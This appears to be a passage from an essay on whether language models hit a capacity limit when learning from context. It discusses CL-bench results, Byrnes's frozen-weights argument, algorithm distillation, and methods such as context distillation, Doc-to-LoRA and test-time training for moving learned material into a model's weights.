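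These scores are low for inputs that fill only a small part of the window, but the marking is strict. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion independently 90% of the time would solve about 17% of tasks of average length. Between a third and a half of the failed answers contained formatting errors, which may not reflect a failure to learn the material.

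Solving rates on CL-bench fell as inputs got longer, by more than 20 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5. However, the longer inputs belonged to different tasks, which may have been harder for other reasons. Each context also has a fixed length, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much each extra page helps. Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks that required them to infer laws from data or work within a simulated environment. Models therefore make poor use of much of the new material in their prompts, but CL-bench does not show that they stop learning from it at some point.

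### Rival explanations

Once a model has learned everything there is to learn from the data, its performance will level off even if it has no capacity limit. This may explain Qwen's plateau and the results on the maths and science tests. It cannot explain why performance falls, or why it keeps improving with fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

Learning might also stop early because items in the prompt interfere with each other. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed prompts containing several regression tasks in a row. A model with linear attention predicts each task using an average over all the tasks so far. Suppose the outputs equal the inputs in one task and minus the inputs in the next, with equally many examples of each. The model will predict roughly zero for the later task, and adding more examples of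 both in equal numbers will not help.

Softmax attention can be more selective, but the failures on lists of random pairs suggest it often isn't selective enough. If interference remains even after thorough training, it is better described as the cause of a capacity limit than as an alternative to one.

An example's position could matter too. *ReasonCACHE* cites evidence that models use information less reliably when it is further away, and adding examples pushes the earlier ones back. If position is the cause, rearranging the prompt could restore the lost performance.

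Models, like Joo and Klabjan's networks, may also have had too little training on long prompts. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes an experiment that lengthened prompts in two ways. Both improved performance at first, but it eventually fell below its level with no examples. The paper concludes that length alone can cause the decline, which would fit either position effects or a lack of long training prompts.

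### An experiment to separate them

To separate these explanations, researchers need a source for which they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer at every prompt length. They could use a large set of named coins, with each coin's bias drawn from a uniform prior. The prompt would state this prior, and each line after that would give a coin's name and the result of one flip. The correct forecast for any coin would then come from applying Laplace's formula to that coin's own flips.

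Ten thousand flips of a single coin contain only about 6 bits of information about its bias. Ten flips of each of 1,000 coins contain about 1,200 bits about their biases, in a prompt of about the same length. Changing the number of coins therefore changes how much there is to learn without changing the length. Other changes would test the remaining explanations:

| Change | Kept the same | Explanation tested |
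|---|---|---|
| Spread the other flips over more coins | Total length, and the number and position of the tested coin's flips | Interference |
| Move the tested coin's flips to the start, middle or end | Total length and number of coins | Position |
| Add irrelevant text | All the flips and their order | Length |
| Train the model further on other long prompts | The test prompt | Too little training at that length |

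If the model's loss levelled off while staying close to that of an ideal Bayesian predictor, the model would have mastered the task. A capacity limit would appear as a gap between the two losses that grew with the number of coins, wherever the tested flips were in the prompt, and that remained after training on long prompts. A wrong prior would also cause a gap, but that part of the gap should shrink as the prompt includes more flips of each coin.

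Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same flips would show whether it can learn the biases through weight updates. Testing versions of the model with different context windows would show whether the limit depends on the window's length.

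## What a limit would mean for models that keep learning

Byrnes's argument against continual learning from context prompted Dearnaley's question. It is about what a network with frozen weights could learn from a prompt of any length, so it doesn't depend on finding a plateau in a learning curve.

### The argument from frozen weights

Byrnes uses reinforcement learning as the standard for real continual learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them. One such program, the deep Q-network of 2013, learned to play Atari games from random starting weights, without expert play to copy.

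Suppose a transformer trains to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps, and the developers then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the play it saw. But Byrnes doesn't expect it to go on improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies that its teacher had not yet discovered, even if all those moves fit in its context window. The argument has three steps:

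1. With frozen weights, a model can respond to its context only with functions that its forward pass already computes.
2. Millions of steps of reinforcement learning, or years of human study, lead to knowledge far outside that set.
3. A longer context changes the input to those functions but not the functions themselves, so it cannot replace changes to the weights.

If an ideal imitator's hypotheses covered every possible program, they would include the deep Q-network's learning algorithm. A transformer can only learn whichever forward pass comes closest to that algorithm. Byrnes accepts that a transformer might reproduce about a minute of human learning, and cites von Oswald and colleagues' work on gradient steps inside attention layers.

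A thought experiment applies this to language models. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra from the training data, train a model on the rest, and put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the textbooks don't answer directly.

The predicted failure comes from how the concepts build on each other. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a model that has to work out each concept from the one before it may run out of layers.

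### Whether written reasoning gets round it

A reasoning model can write down what it has worked out and read it again from the first layer, which removes the fixed limit on the number of steps. Byrnes replied that this written reasoning only gives the model more text to study. At each new token, the model has to make sense of the whole text "with fresh eyes", using the same weights and a single forward pass. A student who sent her finished notes back to her past self would not save herself much study, because the learning took place in her brain, not in the notes.

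The reply is wrong about calculation. Suppose a prompt defines 500 quantities, each as a sum that includes the previous one. A model that could work out one quantity per layer would never reach the last in a single pass, but it could write out the values one by one. This works because each value is an ordinary number, which the first layer already represents. A new concept may have no ready-made token. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can describe a new concept in terms that its early layers can use. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that reinforcement learning could teach models to write such descriptions, but conceded that current models were bad at it.

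Byrnes also pointed out that, as of March 2026, mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. By the end of that year, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. A solution counts against Byrnes's argument only if the model's weights stayed fixed during the work and the proof needed concepts far from those in training. The finished proof doesn't show whether either condition was met, because the system may have updated its weights by training on its own attempts, and a new proof can consist entirely of old concepts.

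### Near and distant hypotheses

Dearnaley disputes the sharp boundary in Byrnes's argument. In Dearnaley's graded version, the further away hypotheses are, the more evidence they take to reach and the more often they are missing.

Of these two effects of distance, a low prior matters much less, because evidence can overcome it quickly. Suppose the right account of a new field has a prior of one in 2^10,000. By Ortega and colleagues' bound, an exact Bayesian learner loses at most 10,000 bits in total by not knowing that account at the start, or 0.05 bits per token over a textbook of 200,000 tokens. A low prior alone would therefore not stop an ideal learner from mastering the textbook, but no number of textbooks would be enough if the hypothesis were missing altogether or the network couldn't compute it.

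Varying the thought experiment would help distinguish the two views. Developers could withhold only eigenvectors from one model, eigenvectors and determinants from another, and all of linear algebra from a third. Dearnaley's version predicts that the models would be able to learn gradually less from the textbooks as more is withheld.

### Learning algorithms that training produces

Byrnes's premise about frozen weights is true of any network, but one of the fixed functions could be a learning algorithm. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to produce one by training a transformer to imitate other programs as they learned.

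The DeepMind researchers ran reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and recorded each program's whole history, from early failures to good play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding stretch of history. Because play improved over each history, the transformer could predict well only by inferring what slightly better play would look like. At test time, they froze its weights and gave it new tasks, with only its own attempts as context.

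In Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. A harder game hides both a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. The transformer improved with practice on both games and ended near the best possible score. It needed less experience than the programs it had imitated, though those programs eventually scored slightly higher. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. Nearly optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

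*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critique posted online, offers a simpler explanation. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is. A transformer could wander until it receives a reward, then return to the same square in every later episode. This is also consistent with the expert-trained transformer failing, since its training histories contained no failures from which it could learn to change its behavior.

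The tasks certainly involved little learning. Choosing one of 81 squares takes 6.3 bits of information, and choosing a key and a door takes 12.7. One experiment shows some flexibility. In a game with ten levers, the odd-numbered levers nearly always paid out in training and the even-numbered ones in testing, and the transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. But favouring whichever lever has paid most would be enough to achieve that.

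Byrnes similarly complains that later work in this field fails to distinguish between learning a skill from a teacher and learning how to learn. Byrnes proposes cutting off the training histories well before the teacher stops improving. A transformer that had acquired a real learning algorithm should then improve beyond the best play in its training data. The experiment by Laskin and colleagues could not show this, because they ran each teacher until it converged on the best play.

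Byrnes also holds that no form of training can teach a frozen network to keep learning indefinitely. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* provides some evidence against this. It describes networks trained both to master new tasks and to remember old ones. They learned their own procedure for learning several tasks in sequence from context, and largely stopped forgetting earlier tasks. But learning a few tasks without forgetting them is still far short of building new knowledge over millions of steps.

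### Notes and longer windows

A model might not need new concepts to be useful at work. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up. If a model with a window of a million tokens reserves half of it for the current task and adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, it can run for 50 days before the memories fill the other half. By then a newer model may be available to take over the notes and condense them.

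Developers could also train models to write better notes by rewarding them for how well later copies perform with those notes. But even by the essay's account, a model's intelligence would improve only when the next model arrives. The notes would therefore help models retain information, but they don't answer Byrnes, who compares such a memory to giving a prehistoric human a database of facts about lasers, which would be useless to that person without years spent learning optics.

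Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic about context in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described in-context learning as a slightly weaker, shorter-term form of human learning on the job. He was not certain, but said that together with pretraining and reinforcement learning it "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He gave the example of a model reading a codebase that a new employee might take six months to understand. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, whereas a video editor spends months learning an employer's tastes, most of which nobody writes down.

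Amodei also called longer context an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer prompts and find room for larger caches, and a model trained only on shorter prompts may do worse on long ones. If that training gap fully explains the plateaus researchers have measured inside the context window, the plateaus are a fault of training and not a capacity limit. Byrnes's objection would remain even if developers fixed them, because it applies to a model that uses a long context perfectly but lacks the concepts to understand it.

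### Moving what a model has learned into its weights

If capacity is the only thing that runs out, Dearnaley's cycle of learning in context and then training the result into the weights offers a way round it. One method for the training step is context distillation, which trains a model without the context to imitate the same model with it. For a context c, question x and answer y, training minimises

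`KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )`

where p is the original model and p′ the updated one. For example, the two-bias learner forecasts heads with a probability of 0.68 after heads, heads, tails. Distillation would make it forecast 0.68 with an empty prompt, so that its old posterior becomes its new prior.

The choice of questions matters because a model could match the 0.68 by treating the coin as having a fixed bias of 0.68, and it would then learn nothing from further flips. To remain a good learner, it also has to match the original's forecasts after more flips, such as 0.76 after another head.

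Distillation normally requires separate training for each document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the result in one pass. This network takes the activations that a document produces in a language model and outputs a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. The language model was Gemma 2 2B, and the second network had 309 million weights.

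In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text. The second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its context window, without being given the text again. Accuracy declined gradually for longer texts. A four-digit number contains only about 13 bits, so the test shows that information from beyond the window can reach the weights, but it doesn't show that a large amount can.

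The next table is for a harder test, whose questions require combining facts from long documents. A score of 1 means the updated model did as well as the original model did with the document in its prompt.

| Method | Score | Update time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 seconds |
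| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 73 seconds |

Distillation on the test question is a rough upper bound, since a developer would not normally know the question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that their method may also bias the adapted model to treat every later question as being about the document.

Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks, makes a separate adapter for each one and then joins the adapters. This is not yet the full cycle, because the model reads every chunk with its original weights and can't use what it learned from earlier chunks to understand later ones.

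The same approach works on much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a network that writes adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the original model's. This measures how well the model can reproduce a document given the preceding words. The network's designers had not yet measured whether the adapters help with real tasks.

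### Training on the context as it arrives

Test-time training runs gradient descent on the prompt instead of imitating gradient descent. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After each block of 1,000 tokens, it updates some of its weights with one gradient step on the next-token loss for that block. Pretraining prepares the model for this by minimising its loss after such updates rather than before them. Tandon and colleagues describe this as learning to learn at test time.

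Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a prompt of 128,000 tokens allows 128 updates in a row. The number of dependent steps therefore grows with the length of the text, whereas a frozen transformer reading the same text has a fixed number of layers. This answers the part of Byrnes's argument about depth, but it requires the weights to change as the model reads.

With 3 billion weights, the model had a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it also ran 2.7 times as fast. The reduction in loss came mostly from tokens early in the text. In a smaller model, test-time training reduced the loss by a little under 1% even when attention covered the whole context, so attention alone was evidently leaving some useful information in the cache unused. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*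 (2026) attributes failures on long prompts to the same problem: the evidence is present, but the model doesn't carry it forward reliably enough to affect its predictions.

But the updates did not preserve details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and their model 6%. Their model's attention reaches only the last 8,000 tokens, about 6% of that text, so the model seems to have found the key only when it was within that range. In Chlon and Huang's terms, weights that hold the general character of a text can still have a large storage loss for its details. A system that keeps learning would probably need a searchable record as well.

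How much the weights can hold also matters. Updating six of the smaller model's 24 layers let it keep pace with full attention as the context grew, but updating only one or three did not. Moving knowledge into the weights therefore replaces one capacity limit with another, though the new one may be much higher.

Tandon and colleagues reduced the risk of catastrophic forgetting by updating only the last quarter of the layers and giving each of those a second feed-forward part that never changes. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights intact, so removing it restores the original model, but a model that has to use hundreds of adapters at once loses that protection. According to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, forgetting is not usually caused by a lack of capacity, because the same networks can typically do well on old and new tasks when trained on both together. Mixing old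 data into each round of training should therefore help, though it takes more computation.

### If the right hypothesis is missing

The cycle can fail even when every step works, because a model that learns only to imitate itself cannot acquire a hypothesis it never had. Flips of a coin with a bias of 0.6 make the two-bias learner almost certain that the bias is 0.8, and perfect distillation would make that belief its new prior. Each further round would start from the wrong answer and make the learner more confident in it.

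Gradient descent on the flips themselves could escape the limit, because it fits the model to the data rather than to the model's own forecasts. It is much less certain that gradient descent could learn a new field of mathematics from a few textbooks. Pretraining forms concepts from trillions of tokens, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that updates based on a day's work tend either to be very small or to cause catastrophic forgetting.

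A model's own output can also carry new information if something outside the model selects it. If one attempted proof in a thousand passes a proof checker, training on the proofs that pass makes these rare successes common. But this doesn't help with a problem if every attempt fails. Byrnes accepts that repeating this process would count as real continual learning, since the weights change, but doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts this way. Byrnes points out that human mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof checkers.

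Changing the weights also doesn't necessarily mean learning something new. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on a paper of the same name, describes a model that can adjust its own 27 billion weights. The model was tested on repairing a deliberately broken version of itself, a task that larger models did better. Repair restores an ability the model had before, whereas Byrnes's question is about abilities that no earlier version had.

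The cycle is more likely to work if the obstacle is depth. Suppose a model can just about learn matrices from the first chapter of a textbook, but has no layers left for eigenvectors. Writing the first chapter into its weights could let its early layers represent matrices directly, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. Even imitation would help, since the model can already compute the right idea and only needs to do so in earlier layers. On Dearnaley's graded view, each round would make some distant hypotheses reachable.

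Byrnes's experiment could test this with three copies of a model that was never trained on linear algebra. The first would get the whole textbook in its prompt. The other two would get one chapter at a time and update their weights after each, one by distillation and the other by training on the text. If both beat the first copy on problems whose answers aren't in the textbook, the obstacle was probably depth or capacity. If only the copy trained on the text beat it, the obstacle was more likely a missing hypothesis.
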